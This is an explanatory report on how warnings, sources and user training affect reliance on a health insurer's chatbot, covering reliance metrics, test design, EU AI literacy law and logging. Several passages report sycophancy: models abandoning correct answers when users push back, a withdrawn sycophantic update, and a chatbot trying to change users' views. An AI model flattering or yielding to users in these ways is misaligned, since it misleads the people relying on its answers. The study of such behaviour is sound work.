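These figures come from trivia questions and may not hold for insurance, but they show how much a casual phrase can influence people. A language model may add "I'm sure" because the phrase is common in its training text rather than because the answer is more likely to be right. When expressions of doubt appear at random, people discard good and bad answers alike. The insurer should therefore not let the model choose these phrases. Its software could use one fixed phrase for each measured level of reliability, and change the phrase when the measurements change. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues described in the review, matching the wording to the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between how accurate people thought the answers were and how accurate they were.

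A warning is more useful when it gives a specific reason for the uncertainty. Compared with "I'm not sure," a message like "I can't find this scan in your plan" helps a health plan member see what is missing and work out what to ask a clerk.

### Sources and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people catch a chatbot's mistakes. In August 2024, 308 US adults answered difficult yes-or-no questions with the help of an invented chatbot that was right half the time. Some of its answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, some with three links to relevant web pages, some with both and some with neither.

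| What accompanied the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers often seemed more convincing than the true ones. Explanations made people agree more with both true and false answers. Sources made them agree more with true answers and less with false ones, which is what a warning should do.

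AI explanations can mislead even people with some training. In a trial with 111 medical students, misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). Practising doctors were also vulnerable to planted errors, even after 20 hours of AI training, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

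The insurer should not necessarily remove all explanations, because they may help when few answers are wrong. With half the answers wrong, people who saw only sources reached the right answer 52.6% of the time, slightly more than the 51.5% for people who saw both sources and explanations. If only 2% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, the order would reverse, with 72.6% right for sources alone and 78.8% for both. But this calculation counts all mistakes equally, and a member who doubts a correct answer may lose ten minutes on the telephone, while one who believes a false answer may owe $1,200, the invented average used earlier.

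Participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and some took the presence of links as a sign of quality. The sources in the experiment were real and relevant, but links to the wrong page could make a false answer look just as credible. Printing the plan clause beside the claim lets members check it without opening a link. The insurer's software should copy the clause from the plan document, because a model asked to quote it may invent the text.

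### Warnings that people stop seeing

People stop noticing a permanent error warning, just as they stop noticing an identity notice. When a chatbot is usually right, its users also have repeated evidence that they can ignore the error warning. If 2% of its answers about coverage are wrong, the warning appears beside 49 right answers for every wrong one.

The alternative is to show a warning only when the risk is high. The insurer's software could show one when it finds no matching clause, when two answers to the same question differ, or when the chatbot has done poorly on the topic in tests. Suppose these triggers mark a tenth of the 300,000 coverage answers a year and catch 60% of the 6,000 wrong ones (invented figures).

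| | Standing line | Triggered warning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a warning | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| Share of those answers that are wrong | 2% | 12% |
| Wrong answers without a warning | 0 | 2,400 |

The triggered warning is six times as informative, and members would rarely see it. Someone with five conversations a year would see it about once in seven years, and someone with fifty would see it once or twice a year. However, 2,400 wrong answers would still carry no warning, and members who have learned that the insurer marks doubtful answers may assume that it has checked the rest. The insurer should therefore also keep a small permanent warning and print the plan clause beside every coverage answer.

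No experiment described here shows whether this would work for long. Zhou, Tu and their colleagues showed each participant the risk cards once, and say that nobody knows whether the effect lasts. Kıyak and colleagues used three cases, and Yazan and colleagues used six questions. The review found few field studies of chatbots that organisations offer to their own customers. People should get used to triggered warnings more slowly than to a permanent line, but this is a reasonable expectation, not a finding. It is also unknown whether people who receive hundreds of good answers check less over time, or whether one bad experience makes them check again.

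### A route to a person, or no answer

A member who doubts an answer about coverage needs a way to check it, which usually means asking someone with access to the claim. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that half the members who see a triggered warning contact staff, and that each contact costs the insurer $8. The 15,000 contacts would cost $120,000 a year. If staff answered correctly and the triggers caught each type of error equally well, staff would correct 450 of the 1,500 answers that wrongly promise coverage, saving members $1,200 per answer, or $540,000 in total. They would also correct 270 of the 900 answers that wrongly deny it. Members would get most of the benefit of a service the insurer pays for.

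The insurer's chatbot should decline to answer some questions, such as those about prior approval. But if it only refuses, the member may turn to a general-purpose chatbot that has no access to the plan. The insurer's chatbot should also pass the question on, so the member doesn't have to retype it, and tell the member when to expect a reply.

| Situation | What the member should get |
|---|---|
| The plan states the answer plainly | The answer and the clause |
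| The answer depends on facts the chatbot lacks | The clause, the missing fact and a button for staff |
| The sources conflict, or no clause matches | No answer on coverage, and a transfer to staff |
| The question is about prior approval | A transfer to staff |

A company's advertising must be consistent with its warning. According to the review, promoting a chatbot as reliable discourages the skepticism that the disclaimer is meant to create. If the insurer's emails promise "instant, accurate answers about your benefits", members have good reason to disregard a grey line of text warning of errors.

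### Rewriting the insurer's warning

Suppose that a member asks whether the plan covers an MRI scan of her knee. The chatbot replies that it does, and the usual line appears at the bottom of the window:

> AI can make mistakes. Check important info.

The line does not tell her whether this answer is doubtful, what to check or where. She may not even think of it as applying to a plain "yes". A better reply would build the warning into the answer:

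> Your plan covers MRI scans "when medically necessary" (section 4.2). I can't see your medical records, so I can't tell whether your scan qualifies. I recommend waiting to book until our staff have checked your coverage and whether you need approval first. You can request this by choosing "Ask our staff", and they will reply in writing by tomorrow evening.

The reply names the particular gap, quotes the plan and gives her one thing to do before she can lose any money. It uses the first person, which worked better in the experiment on uncertain wording, but also gives a reason for the doubt. The promise of an answer by tomorrow evening is worth making only if the insurer has the staff to keep it. If answers usually take a week, members will learn to book without waiting.

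This wording would fail a member whose treatment the chatbot cannot find in the plan. "Please don't book yet" is useless to someone who has just concluded that she can't afford to book at all, and she is the member with most to lose from a mistake. She needs a different message:

> I couldn't find this treatment in your plan, but that doesn't mean your plan excludes it. Please don't cancel or delay your care because of this message. Our staff will give you a written decision if you choose "Ask our staff." If your symptoms are getting worse, contact your doctor now.

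## Testing whether a warning works

The insurer's rewritten replies look more useful than a grey line of text, but members might still ignore them or start to doubt correct answers. A warning works if members follow fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers and keep following the right ones. To test this, the insurer has to compare what members decide with and without the warning, on questions whose answers it already knows.

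### Why satisfaction, clicks and stated trust mislead

People can give better ratings to a less reliable chatbot. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. In a test where a simulated user kept pushing for another answer, its accuracy was 59.6% with no special instructions and 81.9% with instructions to put accuracy before agreement. About 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy or improve an email. They found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. These tasks gave them little chance to notice its accuracy, but an insurer's members can't easily tell whether a coverage answer is right either. The sycophantic update that OpenAI had to withdraw also had good ratings and patterns of use.

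Clicks are ambiguous. A member who opens the plan document may not have understood it, and one who doesn't open it may have read the clause shown beside the answer or called the insurer. Clicks can still help explain a result once the insurer knows what members decided.

People's stated trust in AI may not match their behavior. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an AI adviser and answer again. For one group, the adviser argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations, and the students learned each time that it had been wrong. On the fifth question, 61% still adopted its answer. Yet when asked afterwards how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life, the group averaged 2.5 out of 7. The researchers had made sure that the fifth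 question was one each student felt unsure about, which probably raised the 61%. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) also expressed little trust in AI while relying on it heavily.

### The two-stage test

Researchers usually measure reliance by having people answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and answer again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this design in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed. In the insurer's version, a member would read a plan card and decide whether the plan covers a scan. She would then see the chatbot's answer, with or without the warning, and decide again.

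The test counts only cases where the member's first answer and the chatbot's advice differ. If she already thinks the plan covers the scan and the chatbot agrees, her final answer doesn't show whether she relied on the chatbot, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. When they disagree, there are four possible results.

| | Member adopts the chatbot's answer | Member keeps her own answer |
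|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is right | Follows right advice | Ignores right advice |
| Chatbot is wrong | Follows wrong advice | Rejects wrong advice |

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, turn these results into three measures:

- Relative LLM reliance (RLR) is the share of right advice that people follow.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of wrong advice that people reject.
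- The appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) compares how often people follow right advice with how often they follow wrong advice.

ARR = RLR / (1 − RSR)

An ARR of 1 means people follow right and wrong advice equally often, as they would if they tossed a coin or believed everything. A higher figure means they follow right advice more often than wrong advice.

Reporting RLR and RSR separately matters because a combined score can improve when people merely follow the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, so a participant who always followed it would have made good reliance decisions 75% of the time. Showing more information beside the advice raised the share of good decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because participants became more willing to follow the advice. They did not get better at spotting errors.

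### A disclaimer that helped on one task

Bo and colleagues used the two-stage test to evaluate three ways of discouraging blind reliance on GPT-4o. They recruited 400 US participants online and randomly assigned each to one of the three or to a comparison group that saw plain advice. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Accurate answers earned a small bonus. Half of the advice on the LSAT questions was deliberately wrong.

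One group saw a disclaimer after each answer, reminding them to check it because the chatbot might not know their full situation. Another saw the words the model was least certain of highlighted in red or pink. For the last group, the chatbot argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out what it was recommending.

| LSAT questions | RLR | RSR | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
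| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| Unstated answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 |

Only the disclaimer significantly raised the ARR. The other two changes made people reject more wrong advice. Those groups also followed less of the right advice, but that drop could be due to chance. In the jar task, none of the three changes significantly raised the ARR.

Across all groups, people answered 36.0% of the LSAT questions correctly on their own and 46.1% after seeing the chatbot's advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had followed the chatbot whenever it was right and kept their own answer whenever that was right. None of the three changes significantly affected the number of correct final answers, so the disclaimer improved only people's decisions about when to rely on the chatbot.

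This is modest evidence for disclaimers. Testing three changes on two tasks involves at least six comparisons, and six independent comparisons would produce at least one "significant" result by chance about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.95⁶). All three changes also made people rate the advice as less helpful, so a company that went by ratings might have dropped the disclaimer, even though it was the only change that improved the ARR.

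### When a better ratio means worse decisions

The ARR does not depend on how often the chatbot is wrong, so it alone cannot show whether a warning is worth having. Suppose the insurer tests a warning and gets the invented results below. The table applies them to 1,000 cases in which the member and the chatbot disagree, and the chatbot is wrong in 10% of those cases.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
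|---|---|---|
| RLR | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| RSR | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| ARR | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Right advice followed, out of 900 | 630 | 504 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 100 | 50 | 65 |
| Good reliance decisions | 680 | 569 |

The ratio improves, yet members make 111 fewer good decisions. The warning saves them from following 15 wrong answers and makes them ignore 126 right ones. If following a wrong answer costs *W* and ignoring a right one costs *R*, the warning pays only when

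15 × *W* > 126 × *R*, or *W* / *R* > 8.4

For any warning that lowers RLR and raises RSR, with a share *p* of the advice wrong, the condition is

*W* / *R* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (fall in RLR / rise in RSR)

Here the figure is 9 × (0.14 / 0.15) = 8.4. If half the advice were wrong, as in the LSAT experiment, it would be only 0.93, and the same warning would look worthwhile even if both mistakes cost the same. An insurer that copied the experiment's design without adjusting for its own chatbot's error rate could therefore adopt a harmful warning.

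In this example, the warning mostly makes members follow the chatbot less and barely helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Without the warning, they follow 70% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, a gap of 20 percentage points. With it, they follow 56% and 35%, a gap of 21. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) recommend distinguishing between the loss from following AI too much or too little and the loss from failing to recognise when it is the better guide. They measure both by how much the mistakes worsen the outcome, because a mistake matters little when the two choices are almost equally good.

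Whether the warning helps depends on what the member asks the insurer about. Suppose a member who ignores a right answer loses $20 worth of time checking it by telephone. A wrong promise of coverage costs $1,200 in the earlier invented figures, or 60 times as much, so the warning is clearly worthwhile. A wrong copayment costs $30, or 1.5 times as much, and the warning does more harm than good.

Ignoring a right answer can also have far worse consequences than an unnecessary telephone call. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats following a wrong answer as the worse mistake, because it could lead to a wrong dose. But an insurance member who doesn't believe a correct answer that their plan covers a treatment may go without it. The insurer should estimate *R* separately for "covered" and "not covered" answers.

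The 10% is the share of wrong advice among disagreements, which is higher than the chatbot's overall error rate. Suppose the chatbot gets 2% of yes-or-no coverage questions wrong, members get 15% wrong on their own, and their errors are independent. The chatbot and the member disagree when the chatbot is right and the member is wrong (0.98 × 0.15 = 14.7% of questions) or when the chatbot is wrong and the member is right (0.02 × 0.85 = 1.7%). The chatbot is therefore wrong in about 10% of disagreements (1.7 / 16.4).

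The calculation counts good reliance decisions rather than correct final answers. On a yes-or-no question, the two match whenever the member and the chatbot disagree, because one of them must be right. On a question about a copayment amount, a member can reject the chatbot's wrong figure and keep her own wrong figure, and the calculation still counts this as a good reliance decision. It also leaves out cases where the chatbot confirmed a member's first answer and the warning made her abandon it. The insurer should therefore also report the share of correct final answers.

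### Designing the insurer's test

Wrong answers are too rare for the insurer to test the warning using only those that occur naturally. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in RSR from 0.50 to 0.65, it needs about 170 cases per group in which a member starts with the right answer and then sees wrong advice. At the error rates above, that would take about 10,000 questions per group. If the insurer plants errors in half of the answers, it needs only about 400 questions per group, or somewhat more if each member answers several. It can then put the real error rate into the formula.

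Members might grow suspicious if half the answers are wrong, but this may matter less if they don't learn the right answers until the end of the test. Jones and colleagues found that, without feedback, people adopted an adviser's answer 48% of the time when the adviser had always been wrong and 38% of the time when it had always been right. With feedback, they did so 21% and 67% of the time, respectively. In ordinary use, most members don't get quick feedback either, because the bill arrives weeks later.

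The participants should be members of the health plan. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies relied on lay users or people paid to do small online tasks, and the study tasks often had little to do with their experience. Tests with real users are possible. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 computer science students a chatbot tutor for a course assignment. On a question where the chatbot often misled students, those who saw disclaimers in its replies lost an average of 0.05 of a mark and the others lost 0.14, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The two groups' ratings of trust and helpfulness did not differ significantly, so a survey would not have shown any sign of a benefit.

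The insurer should compare results by age, language, reading ability and knowledge of AI. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, detailed warnings made people who knew more about AI more confident in deciding when to use it, while those who knew less lost more trust without becoming more confident. Each subgroup needs about 170 cases of its own, so the insurer should choose a few in advance and recruit enough people for each. If it looks at twenty subgroups afterwards, it will probably find an effect in one of them by chance.

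A single session cannot show whether members will eventually stop noticing a warning, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their disclaimer might not remain effective over long use. The insurer could invite the same members to five sessions over two months and compare the results of the first and last. It should vary the questions and include ordinary ones with right answers, so that members see the warning about as often as they would in real use.

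The two-stage test also changes the behaviour it measures, because answering first makes people think harder. Many members turn to a chatbot because they have no answer of their own. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add that conversations run over many messages and an answer can be partly right, so there may be no single moment at which a person accepts or rejects the advice. They suggest judging what people achieve in the end. The insurer could let another group talk to the chatbot freely and then choose between booking the scan, not booking it and asking staff. The rewritten warning recommends asking staff, so a test that offered only "yes" and "no" would miss the warning's main benefit.

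The insurer should decide beforehand, as with its standards for release, which costs it will use, which subgroups it will examine and what result would justify the warning. For example, it could adopt the warning only if the whole margin of error for the estimated saving is above zero and no subgroup follows more wrong advice than before. Bo, Jones and Zhou and their colleagues all registered their plans in advance.

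### Withholding the warning from some members

The test needs a comparison group, so some members must go without the new warning. This is fair only while the insurer doesn't know whether the warning helps. The insurer should not study how members cope with errors it already knows how to prevent.

The comparison group can keep the existing warning, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who also gave everyone the full information about risks at the end. Both groups should still see the identity notice.

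Testing with planted errors requires more care. The insurer should use invented patients and plans, so that nobody acts on a false answer about their own treatment. Jones and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception, then explained it afterwards and gave them the correct answer to every question. University researchers usually need an ethics board's approval for such a study. A company may not need it, but the insurer could ask an outside board to review its study design.

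A later trial with members' real questions should contain no planted errors. If staff find a wrong answer in either group, they should contact the member and correct it, even though this makes the comparison less reliable. The insurer should decide beforehand how large a difference in harm between the groups would end the trial early.

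## Teaching users and training staff

Even a warning that passes its test depends on the member understanding what the answer leaves open, and on the clerk she then calls noticing if the chatbot was wrong. The insurer can teach some of this beforehand. Where the EU's AI Act applies, it requires the insurer to support training for its staff, but not for its members.

### What each group should be able to do

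AI literacy is the knowledge and skill to use an AI system while understanding its benefits, limits and risks. How much of it people need depends on what they do with the chatbot.

| Group | What they should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Members and other users | Tell which questions the chatbot handles well, recognise an answer that depends on facts it lacks, and reach staff before booking, cancelling or giving up |
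| Staff and contractors who configure or supervise it | Explain why it makes plausible errors, keep its documents current, retest it after every model update, and switch off a function that fails |
| Clerks who take over from it | Check its earlier answers against the plan, correct them openly, and recognise a member in distress |

When a clerk joins a conversation, the chatbot has already given the member an answer. If the clerk reads only the last message, he may build on an error in the first one, and the member will think a person has confirmed it. But a clerk who distrusts everything the chatbot wrote will overturn correct answers.

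### Article 4 of the AI Act

Companies have had a duty to train staff in AI since 2 February 2025, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act Update* (2025). Article 4 of the Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff and others using AI systems for them. Nobody defined "sufficient", and Clemens's *EU AI Act Article 4* (2026) says that a training industry formed around the missing definition.

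The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, 2026) replaced that wording and took effect on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and other people who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. They must consider what those people already know, the setting, and the people the systems will be used on, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of literacy.

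According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had proposed dropping companies' AI literacy duty and leaving it to itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy. Parliament insisted on keeping the duty in a softer form. The regulation's preamble gives the burden on companies, particularly smaller ones, as the reason for softening it.

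Under the German regulator's guidance, Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, companies still have to give staff a general understanding of AI, consider their own legal role and the risks of the particular system, and keep up with changes. They don't need a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer. The regulator recommends keeping records, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. Before the amendment, the Spanish AI agency AESIA warned that just asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough.

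National authorities have been able to enforce Article 4 since 2 August 2026, and Clemens quotes Commission guidance that says they could impose penalties. The law firm Travers Smith, writing about the original version, thought regulators were more likely to treat poor training as an aggravating factor when punishing another breach. If so, the insurer's training records will matter most after something has gone wrong.

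Companies that use high-risk AI systems face stricter duties on staff competence (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The Act's high-risk list includes AI that assesses risks or sets prices for health insurance. A chatbot that only explains a plan does neither, but the insurer would have to reconsider whether the chatbot is high-risk if it began using members' conversations to set premiums.

### Whether the public can demand education

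Article 4 covers people who work for a company or act on its behalf, so it gives the public no right to education. A health insurer, for example, has to consider its members only when it trains its staff. The Act's definition of AI literacy and the amendment's preamble both mention "affected persons", but neither creates a duty to teach them.

It is slightly unclear whom a company must train. The law firm Travers Smith reports that the Commission's guidance lists clients among the "other persons" a company may have to train, an interpretation the firm calls perhaps surprising. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, says the key question is whether the person is under the company's organisational control. A call-centre contractor who uses the chatbot to answer members probably is, but a member using it for herself, to ask about her own scan, is not.

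Article 50 does require the provider to make clear to her that she is dealing with a machine. The reasons for teaching her more are moral. For example, the insurer knows better than she does where its chatbot fails.

### What others publish, and what is binding

The most detailed public guidance is for schools. On 18 June 2026, the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, presented a framework of 19 competences (European Commission, *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*). One competence is deciding whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces. In an exercise from the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), pupils plan a tourist's visit to their home town and check AI restaurant recommendations against other sources. More advanced pupils examine chatbot screenshots for features that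 may be there to keep people talking, such as "streak" counts and overly agreeable replies. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, stresses that pupils should also learn when not to use AI.

UNESCO published its own AI competency frameworks for students and teachers in 2024. *Are AI Frameworks complicit in turning schools into AI testing grounds* (2026), an article on the website of Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, complains of a "dizzying number" of frameworks and indexes.

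Adults have less guidance to draw on. In November 2026 EU education ministers called for people to learn to use AI critically at all stages of life, according to the Council of the EU's *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026). They also asked the Commission to work on frameworks beyond primary and secondary school, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for AI literacy at every level of education and work* (2026). The American Psychological Association's November 2025 health advisory is narrower, advising people not to rely on chatbots in place of a qualified mental health professional. The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large generative models is mainly for governments, technology companies and health care providers.

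AI developers publish free lessons, including OpenAI Academy and Anthropic's AI Fluency course. Kennedy (2026), in *AI Literacy Review*, lists Google's AI Quest among new tools for young people. Such lessons can be accurate and still serve as marketing, since people who learn on a company's product may keep using it. Readers can check whether a lesson includes tasks for which people should not use the product.

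Developers' terms for business customers have more force, because they are part of a contract. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 treated decisions about insurance coverage as high-risk. If a business used the model for such decisions in a consumer product, a qualified professional had to review the advice before the consumer received it, and the business had to disclose the use of AI. If that rule covered the insurer's chatbot, the insurer could not use the model to give unreviewed advice on coverage. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 barred tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional, and Google's terms for the Gemini API barred medical advice. Microsoft's code of conduct has required business customers to provide human oversight and feedback channels. Developers revise these terms often, so the insurer has to read the version in its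 own contract.

| Material | Status for the insurer |
|---|---|
| Article 4 | Binding where the AI Act applies |
| The developer's business terms | Binding by contract, though members usually cannot enforce them |
| Regulators' guidance on Article 4 | Advisory, but useful evidence of what an authority expects |
| School frameworks and health bodies' advice | Advisory |
| Developers' free courses | Voluntary, and partly marketing |

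### Whether teaching changes what people do

Training can make people's decisions worse. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked management consultants to analyse a fictional company, a task designed to be beyond GPT-4's ability. About 84% of consultants without AI gave the right recommendation, compared with about 70% of those given GPT-4 alone and about 60% of those given GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it. Current models are far more capable, so these figures don't reflect what AI can do now. But teaching people to get more out of a tool could still increase their reliance on it without helping them notice when it fails.

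A better lesson might describe where the AI fails. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews or to classify satellite images or birds. Some worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's answers, and others saw those answers plus a note whenever the AI was weak on that kind of item, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

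On the review and bird tasks, people who saw the notes were significantly more accurate than people working alone. They did no better on satellite images, which people already classified correctly about 90% of the time. They were not significantly more accurate overall on any of the three tasks than people who saw the AI's answers without notes. Each group had only about 25 people per task, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit.

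The notes worked best when people could act on them. Participants could tell two similar woodpeckers apart on their own. They did worse when they saw the AI's wrong answers, and the notes restored their accuracy. Notes on fake reviews did not help people judge the flagged reviews, probably because people who knew the AI was unreliable still could not tell which reviews were fake. The insurer's members are in the same position if they learn the chatbot is weak on prior approval but have nobody to ask.

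People also relied more on the AI when an item had no note. That was sensible in the experiment, because the AI was right on 95% of those items. If the insurer tells members about some of its chatbot's weak topics, it should expect them to trust the chatbot more on the rest, including any weak topics the insurer left out.

Teaching users about sycophancy has had mixed results. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people with little chatbot experience to rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with GPT-4o. Halfway through, everyone watched a short video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned to keep their own assumptions out of prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence.

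After the sycophancy lesson, the odds that GPT-4o would repeat a person's wrong item at the same rank were about a quarter of those expected from the other group's results. But it repeated just as many wrong items in total, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. The small study presents its results as preliminary. It suggests that AI literacy alone may not be enough and that the systems also need to change.

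Self-reported knowledge is easier to improve. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people whose training had them play the part of a language model rated their AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in the control group, a moderate difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. These ratings don't measure whether people can catch an error. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups.

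Even a very short lesson may have some effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a conversation made people harder to persuade. The researchers measured people's views before and after at least three exchanges with a chatbot that was trying to change those views. But users who learn only to resist a chatbot may also ignore its correct answers.

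Longer courses can also fail. The practising doctors described earlier remained vulnerable to planted errors after 20 hours of AI training. The insurer should therefore judge its lessons by what members and clerks decide afterwards, not by their attendance or confidence.

### People the lessons miss

School lessons will not reach a 75-year-old using the insurer's chatbot for the first time. An introduction on the insurer's website will miss people who skip it, cannot read it easily, or use a relative's account. Clinic receptionists may never see it. Some members will read it in January and have forgotten it by August, when they are in pain and need an answer.

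The people who most need a lesson on checking chatbot answers may also be the most likely to skip it. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trust chatbots more tend to check the answers less. These people also have little reason to sit through the lesson.

The insurer can reach more people by offering the introduction as audio and in every language the chatbot uses, printing it in the letter that comes with the plan card, and repeating the relevant sentence when a member asks about a treatment. The insurer should still assume that many members have learned nothing from the introduction, and should not release the chatbot to the public until it is safe for them too.

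### Whether education shifts the burden to users

Critics can fairly object that a company that teaches users to catch its errors is asking them to do its work. If 200,000 members each spend a minute on an introduction, they give up more than 3,300 hours, whereas fixing the fault would take none of their time. At an invented value of $20 an hour, those hours are worth about $67,000. To offset that, the introduction would have to prevent about 56 of the 1,500 false promises of coverage a year in the earlier example, at $1,200 each.

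A lesson, like a warning, can become an excuse. A manager may find it easier to add a slide about checking answers than to pay for a reliable check. The insurer should not make members tick a box saying they understand the risks, and it should be equally responsible for a false answer whether or not the member took the lesson.

Despite the objection, the insurer should still teach its members something, because they may also ask ChatGPT about their plan, and the insurer controls neither ChatGPT's answers nor its warnings. Knowing that a chatbot cannot see their medical records would protect them there too. The insurer should teach members only about problems it cannot fix, and reconsider each lesson whenever it improves its own chatbot.

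### A one-minute introduction

Cabrera and colleagues recommend describing an AI system's failures in a way that is simple, limited to common or serious faults, and clear about what to do. For the insurer, that might produce the following:

> This chatbot can find forms, deadlines and the parts of your plan that mention a treatment. **It can't see your medical records**, so if your coverage depends on your diagnosis, ask our staff before you book. **It can miss a treatment that your plan covers**, so don't cancel or delay care because of its answer. Ask our staff for a written decision. **It can misread an unusual question**, so each reply starts by repeating your question. If that isn't what you asked, ask again or talk to a person. Try an example. The chatbot tells you that your plan covers knee scans "when medically necessary". Can you book? You can't yet, because the chatbot doesn't know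 whether your scan qualifies. Choose "Ask our staff".

This is about 125 words, which leaves most readers time to think about the question. The answer should stay hidden until the member has chosen "yes" or "not yet". Members should be able to skip the introduction and find it again later, since some will arrive with an urgent problem.

The introduction leaves out wrong copayments and prior approval because the insurer should already have fixed both faults, leaving members nothing to learn about them. It also doesn't explain how language models work, because members can act on all three points without that explanation, and it made no clear difference in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

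### A staff exercise with planted errors

Clerks could practise on 24 invented conversations, each ending at the moment the chatbot hands over to them. Eight contain an error by the chatbot. The clerk has the plan documents and must decide what to tell the member. The set might include these cases:

| What the conversation contains | What the clerk should do |
|---|---|
| The chatbot said that a scan needs no approval, but it does | Tell the member not to book yet, and start the approval request |
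| The chatbot said that the plan excludes an inhaler, but it covers it | Correct the answer, ask whether the member has been missing doses, and direct them to medical help if needed |
| The chatbot changed its answer after the member insisted, without new facts | Go back to the plan and explain which answer was right |
| The chatbot was right, but the member is angry about it | Confirm the answer, show the clause and explain how to appeal |
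| The chatbot was right about a bill, but the member also wrote that there is no point going on | Follow the crisis procedure before discussing the bill |

The insurer should score both the errors clerks catch and the correct answers they overturn. A clerk who rejected all 24 answers would catch all eight errors but also overturn 16 correct answers. Twenty clerks would together have 160 chances to catch an error, enough to show roughly which errors the team tends to miss. Eight chances per clerk are too few to rank individuals, and clerks who fear punishment may learn to reject everything.

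A third of the practice conversations contain an error, which is a higher share than clerks will see at work. In the earlier hypothetical example, 12% of the answers that triggered a warning were wrong. Clerks may become less careful when most of the answers they check are right, so the insurer could occasionally add an invented case to their ordinary queue. It should tell them beforehand that it does this, and explain the result of each case within a day or so, while they still remember their reasoning.

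The staff who configure the chatbot need a different exercise. A colleague could load last year's copayments into a test copy of the chatbot, or delete one of its instructions, without telling them what changed. The insurer would then learn whether the staff's routine checks find the fault and how long it takes to find. If nobody notices the fault within a week, the checks need more work before the team relies on them for the real chatbot.

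## Monitoring, correction and liability after release

A colleague who plants faults in a test copy of the chatbot can only plant ones that somebody has already thought of. Members will run into others after release. The insurer has to find those faults, stop them and remedy the harm they caused. If it doesn't, a court may have to decide who pays.

### What to log and for how long

An insurer should keep enough records for staff to check a chatbot's answer months later. These include the whole conversation, the plan clauses that the software supplied, any warning on the screen, and the versions of the model, instructions and documents in use at the time. Without the document version, staff couldn't tell whether the chatbot misread the plan or correctly read an outdated version from last year.

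Companies should keep the log for as long as harm can take to appear. For example, a bill may arrive weeks after a scan, and an appeal may follow months later. The periods below are invented.

| Record | Who can read it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | A small review team | 12 months, or until the appeal deadline passes if that is later |
| Conversation in a complaint or lawsuit | The people handling the case | Until the case closes |
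| Topic, language and type of error, with no name | Staff and approved researchers | Five years |

The chatbot doesn't need access to this log, so the insurer can clear the chatbot's memory early and still keep a locked copy for reviewers. The insurer must also be able to suspend deletion, because American courts generally expect a company to preserve relevant records once it foresees a lawsuit.

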